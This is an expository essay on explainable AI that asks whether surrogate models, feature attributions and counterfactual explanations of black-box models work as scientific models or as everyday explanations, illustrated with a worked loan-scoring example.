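# Are explanations of machine-learning models scientific models or everyday explanations?

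## Explanation methods and the question in dispute

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. In supervised learning, developers collect past cases with known outcomes and use an optimisation procedure to adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to those outcomes. They then test it on cases they held back. The finished model is a function that takes inputs, such as a person's income and debts, and returns an output, such as a credit score. Lenders use such models to rate borrowers, and courts use them to estimate the risk that an offender will commit another crime.

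People affected by a machine-learning model's outputs want to know the reasons for them, as do many developers. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to supply those reasons. Much of the work in it leaves the original model unchanged and builds a second, simpler model to imitate it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such an imitation is a scientific model, meaning a simplified representation that helps people reason about a system within known limits, or an everyday explanation of the kind one person gives another who asks why something happened. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) took the first view in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, and the dispute examined here starts from that paper.

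### Why developers cannot read their own models

A neural network, the type of model behind most recent advances in AI, consists of small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a signal on if the sum is high enough. Each step is simple arithmetic, but the whole network is hard to understand, partly because there are so many steps. The weights are also hard to interpret because training changes them whenever the network makes a mistake on an example, so nobody chooses a particular weight or records what it is for.

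Even small neural networks are too complex to understand by inspection. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. It had 941 weights, while large networks have hundreds of billions.

The term "opacity" covers several different obstacles. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, follows Jenna Burrell in separating them. A company may keep its code secret, or the people affected may lack the training to read it. Publishing the code and teaching people to read it would remove these two obstacles, but not the third. Developers know how a network's units work, how they connect and which procedure set the weights, but still cannot say why the network does what it does. They do not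 know which features of the world its parts track. Fleisher adds that knowing this might not help much, since the features could be so intricate that they look arbitrary to people. A black-box model is a trained model whose workings people cannot follow, even when they can read its code.

Developers acknowledge that they do not fully understand their own models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge, and that no human can easily decipher the resulting web of connections. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the same year that outsiders are right to be concerned that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, says that even developers often find it difficult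 to predict how and why general-purpose models behave in certain ways.

### Inside workings and outward behaviour

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave lasting names to two things a person might want when trying to understand a model, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. In its strictest form, a person could take the inputs and weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A weaker form requires only that each part have an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Post-hoc explanation accounts for the model's behaviour after the fact, without describing how the model works. Lipton observes that people often explain themselves to one another this way, and that the process by which a person decides may differ from the process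 by which she explains her decision.

A model's type does not determine whether it is transparent. A linear formula, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, looks readable, but Lipton points out that one with enough terms is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, restates the distinction more exactly: post-hoc explanation concerns the function from inputs to outputs, and transparency concerns the parts that compute it. He also warns that even if a refused borrower has no interest in the weights for their own sake, the best explanation of her refusal may have to draw on them.

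Some researchers would avoid the problem by using only readable models. Fleisher reports Cynthia Rudin's argument that these are about as accurate as neural networks for many uses, and where that is true, the case for them is strong. It seems not to be true for image recognition and translation. For those tasks, researchers can either analyze the network's internal parts, which OpenAI describes as a long-term effort that has so far been less immediately useful, or apply an explanation method, which is a procedure that takes a black-box model and produces something meant to explain it.

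### A loan model that can be checked

Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant by the formula

score = income × (4 − debt),

with income and debt both in units of 10,000 euros, and the lender approves anyone who scores 8 or more. An applicant earns €30,000 and owes €20,000. Her score is 3 × (4 − 2) = 6, and the lender refuses her.

Real black-box models have no such readable formula, but this example has one, so anybody can check an explanation method's output against the truth. The applicant and the methods described below have access only to her inputs and the result. As in real models, the effect of one input can depend on another. An extra €10,000 of income adds 2 points to this applicant's score but would add 3 for someone who owes €10,000, so there is no single right number for "the importance of income".

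**Surrogates.** A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the black-box model. A global surrogate covers every input the model may receive. For the lender's model, it might be a tree of two yes/no questions that approves applicants with income of at least 4 and debt of at most 2. The lender's model approves everyone this tree approves, but the tree rejects an applicant with income 3 and debt 1, whom the lender's model accepts with a score of 9.

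A local surrogate imitates the model only in the neighbourhood of one case. The best-known procedure for building one is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It makes up many variants of the case, runs the black-box model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, counting the variants closest to the original most heavily. Formally, it picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the black-box model, π measures closeness to the case, L is the mismatch between f and g in that neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For the refused applicant, a linear surrogate fitted very close to her case comes out at about

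score ≈ 6 + 2 × (income − 3) − 3 × (debt − 2).

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the black-box model. This surrogate is accurate near the point it was fitted around. At income 4 and debt 1 it gives 11, where the lender's model gives 12. At income 8 and debt 4 it gives 10, a comfortable approval, where the lender's model gives 0. A surrogate's domain of validity is the range of inputs over which it can be relied on, and the formula itself does not show where that range ends. The surrogate also depends on the choice of neighbourhood. In an appendix, Wachter and colleagues fitted straight lines to a single curve around the same point, varying only the width of the range. Some lines sloped up and others down, so readers of different lines could reach opposite conclusions about whether raising the input raises the score.

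**Feature attribution.** A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. The weights in the linear surrogate, 2 for income and −3 for debt, are feature attributions. SHAP, another widely used method, measures contributions against a baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with income 5 and debt 1, the baseline score is 15. Changing income to 3 lowers the score by 6, and then changing debt to 2 lowers it by 3 more. If debt changes first, it lowers the score by 5, and income then lowers it by 4. SHAP averages over the two orders and assigns −5 to income and −4 to debt, which sum to the full change from 15 to 6.

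The surrogate's weights make debt look more important, and SHAP with this baseline makes income look more important. Both results are consistent with the lender's formula. The weights describe what a small change in an input would do to the output, whereas the SHAP values divide up the difference between the applicant's output and that of a baseline person. Which person to use as the baseline is an open question. Mittelstadt and colleagues raise it with their own loan example. A model that accepts only valid salaries can be tested only by comparing one valid salary with another, and it is unclear which salary to compare against.

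**Counterfactual explanations.** A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed the method, give the example of a borrower who learns that the lender refused him a loan because he earns £30,000 and would have offered him one if he earned £45,000. A program finds such an explanation by searching for the input closest to the real one that yields the desired output. For the applicant in the earlier example, one explanation is that she would have got the loan with an income of €40,000, and another is that she would have got it with a debt of about €13,300. Both are exactly true of the lender's model, since the method doesn't use a surrogate.

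Which counterfactual is "closest" depends on how distance is measured. In euros, the change to her debt is closer because it is smaller. Wachter and colleagues prefer to divide each change by how much that input typically varies from person to person. If incomes vary twice as much as debts among the lender's applicants, the change to her income is closer by this measure. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals, partly because the choice of measure matters and partly because the closest one may require a change the person cannot make.

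### Three questions

The dispute is about what kind of thing an explanation method produces. The linear formula for the refused applicant is a model of some sort, and the sentence about €40,000 resembles an answer to a question. Räz's working definition of an explanation is an answer to a question of the form "why is it the case that...?" A formula does not obviously meet that definition, although a person can use it to work out answers.

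A further question is what makes an explanation good. Fidelity to the model is the obvious criterion, but it cannot be the only one, since Ribeiro and colleagues concede that only a complete description of the model would be completely faithful, and nobody could read such a description. Wachter and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between a surrogate's accuracy, its simplicity and the size of its domain. Lipton raises a different concern, that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce plausible but misleading explanations.

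Whether an explanation is good also depends on its recipient, who may be a developer asking whether the system works as intended or a borrower asking whether the lender treated her fairly. According to Wachter and colleagues, someone in the borrower's position may want to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change next time. The two counterfactuals serve the last of these aims well, but they do not tell her whether the lender weighed her debt reasonably.

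The answers can be right or wrong independently of each other. Fleisher accepts that surrogates work like scientific models and sees this as a strength, because scientists gain real understanding from models they know are partly false.

In 2019, Mittelstadt and colleagues argued that most explanation methods produce simplified approximations of a black-box model, and that these function more like scientific models than like the explanations that philosophers and psychologists study. They say such approximations can help experts who know their limits, but are likely to mislead lay people who receive them as explanations.

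The paper says that people who request explanations of AI systems are in effect asking for everyday explanations, while the field mostly supplies something closer to scientific models. This mismatch makes the thesis a criticism of the field as well as a classification. But the paper's description of the request is wider than it first appears. It adopts the computer scientist Tim Miller's idea that an everyday explanation says why a particular fact came about, then includes an account of "how a trained model functions in general" among the everyday explanations people want. The refused applicant's question fits Miller's description, but a regulator who asks how the lender's model treats debt across all applicants is not asking about a particular fact. A global surrogate with clearly stated limits might be just what she needs.

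## Everyday explanations

The phrase "everyday explanation" draws on two distinctions. The first concerns completeness, and Mittelstadt and colleagues take it from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben. A full explanation sets out the whole causal chain behind an event and shows why the event had to happen, while a partial one gives only some of the causes. The second concerns subject matter, and Miller (2017) draws it in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. There, an everyday explanation tells someone why a particular fact came about, whereas a scientific explanation deals with general relationships.

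The loan example shows that these two distinctions are separate, because an account of a particular fact can be complete or partial. The lender's formula, the threshold of 8 and the applicant's figures together entail her refusal, so within the model they account for it completely. "You owe too much" is a partial account of the same fact. Mittelstadt and colleagues treat the two distinctions as one, which does little harm, because someone who asks about a single decision rarely wants the complete account. An everyday explanation is one person's answer to another's why-question about a particular event, and it is nearly always partial.

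Miller also separates explaining from finding causes. A program that extracts the causes of an output and displays them does what psychologists call causal attribution. To explain the output, someone must also choose among the causes and convey the chosen ones to another person. Miller thinks much of explainable AI stops at attribution, which is often the easier part because the causes inside a program can be inspected. He leaves non-causal explanations aside, which Kasirzadeh regards as a gap in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021). In her example, the mathematical law of large numbers helps explain why an insurer with more policyholders is less likely to fail.

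Miller concludes from the research that explanations are contrastive, selective and social, and that people care more about causes than about probabilities. Mittelstadt and colleagues base their argument on the first three findings.

### Contrast

Someone who asks why an event happened usually has in mind something else that she expected instead. Miller calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. He gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The foil may be Elizabeth leaving the door closed, Elizabeth opening the window, or Michael opening the door for her. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

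The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) stated the rule behind such cases. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Suppose the refused applicant, with an income of 3 and a debt of 2, asks why the lender refused her rather than her neighbour, who has an income of 3 and a debt of 1 and scored 9. P is her refusal, Q would be the neighbour's refusal, and not-Q is the neighbour's approval. Her debt of €20,000 explains the difference because it is a cause of her refusal and the neighbour has no debt of that size. Her income also contributed to her refusal, but it cannot explain the difference because the neighbour earns the same.

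A contrast can make an explanation much shorter. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of small creatures by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. A full explanation of why it labels a picture as a beetle would include all of these features. To explain why it chose beetle rather than spider, it is enough to say that the creature has six legs, because spiders have eight. Flies and beetles both have six legs, so an explanation of why it chose fly rather than beetle has to include the fly's five eyes and the beetle's two.

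Experiments support the idea that people explain in this way. In one that Miller reports, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. Those describing the robots mentioned more features overall, while those explaining concentrated on the features that set one category apart from another. Lim and Dey found in a series of user studies that people often ask "why not...?" questions of software that adapts to its surroundings.

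Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and that a good answer then traces an unbroken causal chain. Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and adds that traditional theories could account for them even if they were. The case for contrastive explanations of automated decisions doesn't require every why-question to have a foil, because Van Bouwel and Weber agree that people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. An applicant refused a loan they had hoped for is in that position.

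She may still leave her foil unstated. She could be asking why the lender refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but approved her neighbour, or why it refused her this year but approved her last year. If she earned €20,000 and owed nothing last year, she scored 8, and only her debt explains the change, since her income has gone up. Treating "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?" does not help much, because Peter Lipton showed that this amounts to asking for all the causes of P. Miller suggests that a program could assume the foil is the normal case. A patient who asks why a program diagnosed glaucoma would then get a comparison with typical people who do not have it. The baseline person in SHAP also serves as an assumed foil. When SHAP divides up the gap between the applicant's score of 6 and a baseline of 15, the result explains why she scored lower than that person, which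 may not be what she asked.

### Selection

A contrast shortens the list of causes but often leaves several, from which people pick one or two. To study how they pick, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had participants read a story in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car and kills him. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the psychologist Denis Hilton counted over 20 events and 30 causes in it. In one version, Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and in the other he had taken his usual route but left early. Participants imagined themselves as his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Readers of the first version were more likely to undo the route choice, and readers of the second were more likely to undo the early departure. When other participants took the side of the teenager's family, they more often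 undid something the teenager had done.

Miller concludes that people tend to single out abnormal causes. This differs from choosing the least probable event, and Kahneman and Tversky's participants did not simply do that. Hilton and Slugoski give the example of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the air. People prefer to cite the seals because oxygen is present at every launch, even though the oxygen was certain and the fault in the seals only likely.

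People also favour causes that somebody could have controlled or should have avoided. Girotto and colleagues told participants about Mr Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious. He had stopped at a bar, and three things outside his control, such as unusual traffic, had also delayed him. When imagining how events could have gone differently, participants overwhelmingly imagined him not stopping at the bar, wherever the stop came in the sequence. In a similar study by McCloy and Byrne, participants were more likely to name actions they considered inappropriate, such as stopping for a burger.

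Statistics explain an event less well than its causes do. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam. She would not be satisfied to learn that most students scored about 50%, and would want to know what she did wrong. By the same reasoning, a borrower learns little from hearing that most people with her profile default.

These findings are a problem for explanation methods because a credit model has no record of which inputs people find unusual, blameworthy or easy to control. Explanation software usually emphasises the features with the most influence on the output. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that a feature's relevance also depends on the recipient's interests and expectations. In the linear surrogate for the refused applicant, debt has a larger weight than income. But if nearly everyone in her trade owes €20,000 and most earn €50,000, her colleagues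 would probably cite her income as the reason.

### The recipient

Hilton observes that "explain" is a three-place verb, because someone explains something to someone. The explainer fits the explanation to what she thinks the listener already believes. This is another reason not to mention oxygen when explaining the Challenger explosion, since the listener already takes its presence for granted. The listener can also reply, so an explanation may take several exchanges.

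Miller shows what this would require with an invented conversation between a user and the program that sorts small creatures. The user asks why the program labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, and it answers that the creature has eight legs. When the user asks how it arrived at eight, it highlights the legs it counted. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it cites its training examples. The user then objects that an octopus also has eight legs, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. Miller stresses that the exchange is idealised. A surrogate fitted to the program's labels could help with the first question, but the others concern how the program detects legs, what data it learned from and what its designers built it to do.

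Miller suggests that an explainer who wants to win a person's trust could sometimes do better with a more convincing explanation than with a more likely one. Mittelstadt and colleagues see a danger in this, because a dishonest explainer could choose an explanation that discourages someone from contesting a decision. They cite research by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo on how the form of an explanation influences people. In one experiment, participants read about an invented flower that bends over because of a chemical in its stem, and whose bending helps it spread pollen. Those who explained the bending by the chemical were later more likely to expect another flower with the chemical to bend than those who explained it by the spread of pollen. Both explanations were true, but the choice between them changed what people inferred. A lender could therefore steer an applicant with a true explanation,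 so checking that an explanation is true is not enough to protect her.

### Counterfactual explanations of a model's output

Counterfactual explanations are the explanation method that comes closest to this everyday pattern. *Explaining Explanations in AI* recommends contrastive methods for that reason, and *Semantics and explanation* (2020) likewise describes counterfactual explanations as embodying Miller's principles, most strikingly the principle of contrast. Wachter and colleagues find them by solving

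arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f is the black-box model, x is the person's actual input, x′ is the altered input the program searches for, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The squared term measures how far the output for x′ is from y′, and the distance d measures how much x′ differs from x. The number λ sets how much the squared term counts relative to the distance, and the program raises it until the output is close enough to y′. The procedure resembles training a network, except that the program adjusts the input instead of the weights.

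For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

a sum over all inputs k. MAD stands for median absolute deviation, which measures how much an input typically varies from person to person. To compute it for income, one finds the median income, takes each person's distance from it, and finds the median of those distances. Adding up absolute differences, without squaring them, favours solutions that alter only a few inputs, and people find these easier to understand.

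For the refused applicant, x is an income of 3 and a debt of 2, f(x) is 6, and the target y′ is 8. Her two counterfactuals from the earlier example meet that target, since 4 × (4 − 2) is 8 and 3 × (4 − 1.33) is about 8. Suppose MAD is 2 for income and 1 for debt. The distance is 1/2 = 0.5 for the income change and about 0.67 for the debt change. If λ is 0.1, leaving her application unchanged gives a loss of 0.1 × (6 − 8)² = 0.4, which is less than the loss of 0.5 from reaching 8 through income, so the search stops short of the target. If λ is 1, leaving the application unchanged gives a loss of 4, and the search moves much closer to 8.

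The result fits Peter Lipton's condition well. The fact is her refusal, and the foil is approval. Her income of €30,000 is a cause of the refusal, and the corresponding event missing from her history is an income of €40,000. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the altered figures.

The formula does not determine which counterfactual she should hear. An income of 4 and a debt of 1.33 are both correct answers, and so are many mixtures, such as an income of 3.5 with a debt of about 1.71. The distance function ranks them, but someone has to choose the distance function. Wachter and colleagues tested how much this choice matters on their network for predicting law students' grades. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an entrance-exam score of 48, they searched for a change that would lower the predicted result to the average. With ordinary squared distance, almost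 all the change was in the grade average, which fell to an impossible −1.6, while the exam score fell to 45.9. After they scaled each input by its spread, the search returned a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1, so almost all the change was in the exam score.

In the same experiment, the search proposed changing black students' race to white, which is evidence that the network treated them differently because of race. For white students, it proposed changes that did not include race. Wachter and colleagues warn that such a counterfactual is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs on which an output depends. A lender could therefore give a rejected applicant a true counterfactual about income even if the model also penalised her for her race.

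A person might also ask about causes other than the model's inputs. Kasirzadeh describes Nora, a competent job candidate whom a company rejects on an algorithm's recommendation. Nora might want to know whether the training data included people like her, how the algorithm learned from those data, or why it represents her by these features rather than others. A search over her features cannot answer these questions. Kasirzadeh considers explanations of single cases necessary but not sufficient, because people make value judgements at each of these earlier stages.

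A counterfactual about a model also doesn't predict what would happen in the world. It holds every other input constant, while a real applicant who takes a better-paid job may have to borrow money to move. Wachter and colleagues compare a model's output to a belief that need not match reality. If someone trusts a man because he is a Capricorn, it is true that she would not trust him if he had another star sign. This explains her belief but doesn't support astrology. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing related inputs together, such as income and career, so that the altered case is realistic.

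For images, the smallest change that alters a network's output may be useless as an explanation. A program can often make a network label a picture differently by altering it so slightly that people barely notice. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that these alterations, called adversarial perturbations, are counterfactuals. Informally, the altered picture seems to lie just outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations for images until researchers can describe that range better. The problem is much smaller for a loan decision with a handful of meaningful inputs.

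Counterfactual explanations fit Miller's findings best on contrast. They are also selective, but they select by distance rather than by what people consider abnormal or blameworthy. They become social only if the applicant can say which alternative she cares about. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that an alternative case of no interest to the recipient cannot help her judge whether a decision was justified.

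### Reasons ascribed from outside

People usually explain their own decisions by giving reasons, which they mostly describe as beliefs and desires. They rarely list the smallest changes that would have altered the decision. Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends explaining automated decisions in terms of beliefs and desires too, even when such explanations are incomplete and do not describe how the network computes its output. His argument is about what someone needs to judge whether a decision was justified.

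He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics. From the design stance, one uses knowledge of what the parts are for, as when a mechanic consults a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Nobody can follow its electrons in time to predict its next move, but a person who assumes it wants to win and knows the rules can narrow the options to a few good moves.

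Zerilli argues that when an institution gives a machine a job that a person used to do, the same norms should apply to it unless there is a reason to make an exception. Society accepts reasons from judges and officials without asking how their brains work. Human brains are opaque in the same way as neural networks, since both consist of many interacting processes with no simpler description than the interaction itself. It would therefore make little sense to demand a far deeper explanation of a network's decisions than of a person's.

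Besides the comparison with people, he argues that explanations in terms of reasons are useful because they are brief and predict accurately. A council that bans tall buildings could publish brain scans of its members, but residents would learn more from hearing that the council believes the ban is necessary to protect recreational facilities. Predictions can be used to test the stated reasons, because if those reasons were really at work, an observer who knows them should be able to predict what the decision-maker will do in other cases, including new ones. Neither brevity nor predictive accuracy is enough alone. An exact simulation of a person, for example, would predict her behaviour without making it easier to understand.

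Zerilli applies this to a neural network that takes 80 inputs about a prisoner and classifies him as likely or unlikely to reoffend. Its "beliefs" are the facts about the prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training, and its "desire" is to assign a risk score. He claims only that these states help us predict the network in the way that beliefs and desires help us predict a person, not that the network has a mind. Suppose it had learned that offenders are high-risk if their offence is above category 8 and they are over 21, or if they have many previous episodes, and that well-behaved prisoners are low-risk. We could then predict that it would rate a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with a category 7 offence as low-risk. Zerilli also cites Dressel and Farid, who studied a risk tool used in the United States that draws on 137 variables. They found that a classifier using only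 age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool did. Zerilli infers that the tool itself is predictable from those two facts, but two models can be equally accurate and still rate individual prisoners differently.

Prediction can expose a bad reason in the loan example too. "The lender believes that anyone earning under €40,000 is too risky" fits the applicant's refusal, but it wrongly predicts a refusal for her neighbour, who earns €30,000 and got the loan. "The lender believes that someone who owes €20,000 needs to earn at least €40,000" fits every applicant with that debt.

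The comparison with people is weaker in one respect, because a council can state its own reasons, whereas people have to infer a network's reasons from the outside. Zerilli agrees that finding the learned generalisations is the main challenge. He replies that people's stated reasons may also be poor guides to their motives, and that there is no basis for thinking a network's would be worse. He adds that supervised networks are too simple to have deceptive motives. His reply covers credit and parole models, but it does not automatically extend to language models' accounts of themselves.

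A more serious objection is that a reason can fit a model's behaviour without being its cause. Zerilli himself imagines a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but has no information about race. Because both inputs are correlated with race, an explanation that cites race might predict the model's scores well. Zerilli concedes that this explanation would be somewhat misleading, but considers it valuable because it identifies a real pattern that is partly due to discrimination.

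Zerilli's concession is a problem for his account of prediction. He writes that knowing why someone acted requires knowing that the reasons cited were actually at work, and he treats successful prediction as the evidence for this. In the race example, prediction succeeds although race was not at work inside the model. Race also fails Peter Lipton's condition that an explanation must cite a cause, because changing a prisoner's recorded race while keeping his age and criminal history the same would not change his score. Zerilli can answer in part that good reasons must also predict new cases, and that an explanation citing race would predict wrongly for prisoners whose histories do not follow the usual pattern. But if such prisoners are rare, the explanation could still do far better than chance, which is the level of accuracy he asks for.

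How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A campaigner who wants to show that the model's scores affect groups unequally needs to know about race, and Zerilli's standard is reasonable for that purpose. But a prisoner who wants to correct a mistake in his file needs to know the actual cause, which is that the model used his criminal history. A counterfactual explanation would serve him better.

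Zerilli thinks ascribed reasons are not enough when they fail to predict a system's behaviour reliably, or when engineers need to repair, control or improve the system. In those cases he wants explanations at the level of design. He also expects deeper explanations of very simple systems, because their operations hardly amount to decisions and people can follow them step by step.

He also discusses cases in which people know a model's reason but cannot tell whether it is a good one. One system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover than those without it. This was probably because doctors treated the patients with asthma more aggressively, which a reviewer would need to know before relying on the system's recommendations. In other cases, nobody can find a third factor that explains a surprising correlation. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss such a finding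 only because it is counterintuitive, but he accepts that even with a rich explanation of the system, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether its decision was justified.

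## The argument that explanation methods produce scientific models

The linear surrogate for the refused applicant is only a formula and, unlike a counterfactual or an ascribed reason, doesn't answer anybody's question. Mittelstadt and colleagues think such surrogates most closely resemble the simplified models that scientists build of nature.

### What a scientific model is

Many scientific models represent a selected part of the world, which Frigg and Hartmann (2025) call the target system in *Models in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Their examples include a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, billiard balls that stand for the molecules of a gas, and equations for populations of predators and prey. Scientists study the model because it is easier to handle than the target, then draw conclusions about the target. They cannot always apply the model's results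 directly to the target. For example, engineers who test a 1:100 model of a ship cannot find the real ship's water resistance by multiplying the model's by 100, because the two are related in a complicated way that the engineers have to work out first.

The main example in *Explaining Explanations in AI* is Newtonian mechanics. Schools teach it and engineers rely on it for most everyday work, but it is too inaccurate for high-precision work at very large or very small scales. GPS, for instance, needs corrections from general relativity. General relativity and quantum physics also break down outside their own domains, and physicists are still looking for a theory that is accurate at every scale. In principle, a description of every subatomic particle would cover any physical system, but nobody could compute it or follow it. Scientists therefore work with approximations that are accurate for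 the phenomena they care about, in line with the statistician George Box's maxim that "all models are wrong, but some are useful."

The philosopher Mary Hesse described how a model is wrong by sorting its properties into three groups. Those it shares with its target are the positive analogy, those it does not share are the negative analogy, and those nobody has yet sorted are the neutral analogy. When billiard balls are used to model gas molecules, mass belongs to the positive analogy because both have it, and colour belongs to the negative analogy because only the balls have it. The neutral analogy gives scientists something to test, such as whether molecules scatter off one another as billiard balls do, which was once an open question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked well for hydrogen, but whose neutral analogies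 turned out to be negative when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron. Philosophers now usually call a negative analogy an idealisation when modellers build it in from the start.

### The argument of 2019

The argument of Mittelstadt and colleagues has three steps:

1. Scientific models are approximate, and people can rely on them only within a limited domain.
2. Most explanation methods produce approximations of this kind.
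3. People should therefore judge and use the products of these methods as models, which means finding out where each one holds and making sure that its recipient knows.

The developers of the two best-known methods would accept much of this. Ribeiro and colleagues formally define an explanation as a model g from a class of readable models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, proposes viewing "any explanation of a model's prediction as a model itself". Mittelstadt and colleagues add the comparison with science and the duties that come with it. They argue that before someone can trust an approximation, she must know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is unknown. They complain that explainable AI generally avoids testing its approximations or describing their domains. Five years later, *Understanding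 XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) noted that most surrogates in use still lacked rigorous assurances.

Within its domain, a scientific model does have an advantage over an explanation of a single decision. Its user can ask what would happen if the inputs were different and search for contrastive explanations herself. Mittelstadt and colleagues call it a do-it-yourself kit for explanations, better suited to a developer looking for faults than to a borrower, who would have to work out the explanation on her own.

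The step from "approximate" to "scientific model" is weaker than the rest of the argument. A rule of thumb is also approximate and reliable only in some circumstances, but few people would call it a scientific model. The comparison also needs Frigg and Hartmann's condition that a model represents a target and lets people reason about it. Surrogates meet that condition, and most of them resemble what philosophers call phenomenological models, which represent a target's observable behaviour and leave out hidden mechanisms. Whoever gives an applicant a surrogate that is accurate only for cases close to hers ought to tell her so, whether or not the surrogate counts as a scientific model.

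The 2019 paper is conceptual. It did not test what people conclude from surrogates, so its claim that lay people will be misled is a prediction. Its claims about approximation can be checked by calculation. Later writers sometimes cite the paper as if it had tested the prediction. For example, *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) lists it among experimental evaluations of whether explanation methods conform to human expectations.

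### The loan surrogate and its error

The linear surrogate for the refused applicant simplifies to

score ≈ 2 × income − 3 × debt + 6.

To find its error, write income as 3 + u and debt as 2 + v, so that u and v are the changes from her actual figures. The lender's formula becomes

(3 + u) × (2 − v) = 6 + 2u − 3v − uv.

The surrogate keeps the first three terms and drops the last. Mathematicians often approximate a complicated curve in the same way, by writing it as a sum of terms and keeping only the first few. The error, meaning the true score minus the surrogate's, is therefore

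−(income − 3) × (debt − 2).

If only one input changes, one of the brackets is zero and the surrogate matches the lender's model exactly, however large the change. If both inputs change, the surrogate is wrong. Suppose the applicant finds a job that doubles her income to €60,000 and borrows another €10,000 to move there. The surrogate gives her a score of 9, which would get her the loan. The lender's model gives her 6 × (4 − 3) = 6, the same score as before, so the lender refuses her again.

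Hesse's classes fit this case well. The positive analogy includes the applicant's own score, the fact that extra debt lowers it, and the effect of changing her income or her debt alone. The negative analogy includes the surrogate's fixed weight for income. In the surrogate, an extra €10,000 of income always adds 2 points, but in the lender's model it adds 4 for someone without debts and nothing for someone who owes €40,000.

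Which properties belong to the neutral analogy depends on what a person already knows. For a reader who knows the lender's formula, none do. The applicant doesn't know the formula, so she cannot tell whether debt counts equally against people who earn more. She could find out if the lender let her enter an income of 6 and a debt of 3. The example also suggests refining Hesse's scheme, because a property can belong to the positive analogy for some applicants and the negative analogy for others. "Income adds 2 points per €10,000" is true for people who owe €20,000 and false for people who owe €30,000. Mittelstadt and colleagues accordingly ask for a description of the surrogate's domain as well as a list of its properties.

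The same example shows the trade-off between simplicity, accuracy and size of domain. The table gives the largest error, in points, for each of three surrogates when income and debt can both vary by a given amount either side of the applicant's figures.

| Surrogate | Up to €5,000 | Up to €10,000 | Up to €20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × income | 1.75 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 × income − 3 × debt + 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
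| The same, minus (income − 3) × (debt − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest formula ignores debt and is accurate only for people who owe about as much as the applicant. The linear surrogate is more accurate, but its largest error quadruples each time the range doubles. The last formula is exact everywhere because it is the lender's formula written differently. For a real black-box model, a formula that accurate would usually be too long to read.

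Fitting the linear surrogate to a wider area would not solve the problem. Over the €20,000 range, every linear formula is wrong by at least 4 points somewhere. The missing term −uv is −4 at two opposite corners of the range and +4 at the other two, and no linear formula can match that pattern. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved a general result of this kind, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. For any type of surrogate, there is a smallest worst-case error that can be achieved over all inputs. However well a surrogate of that type fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least that big. So nobody can name the best surrogate for a case without first choosing a neighbourhood.

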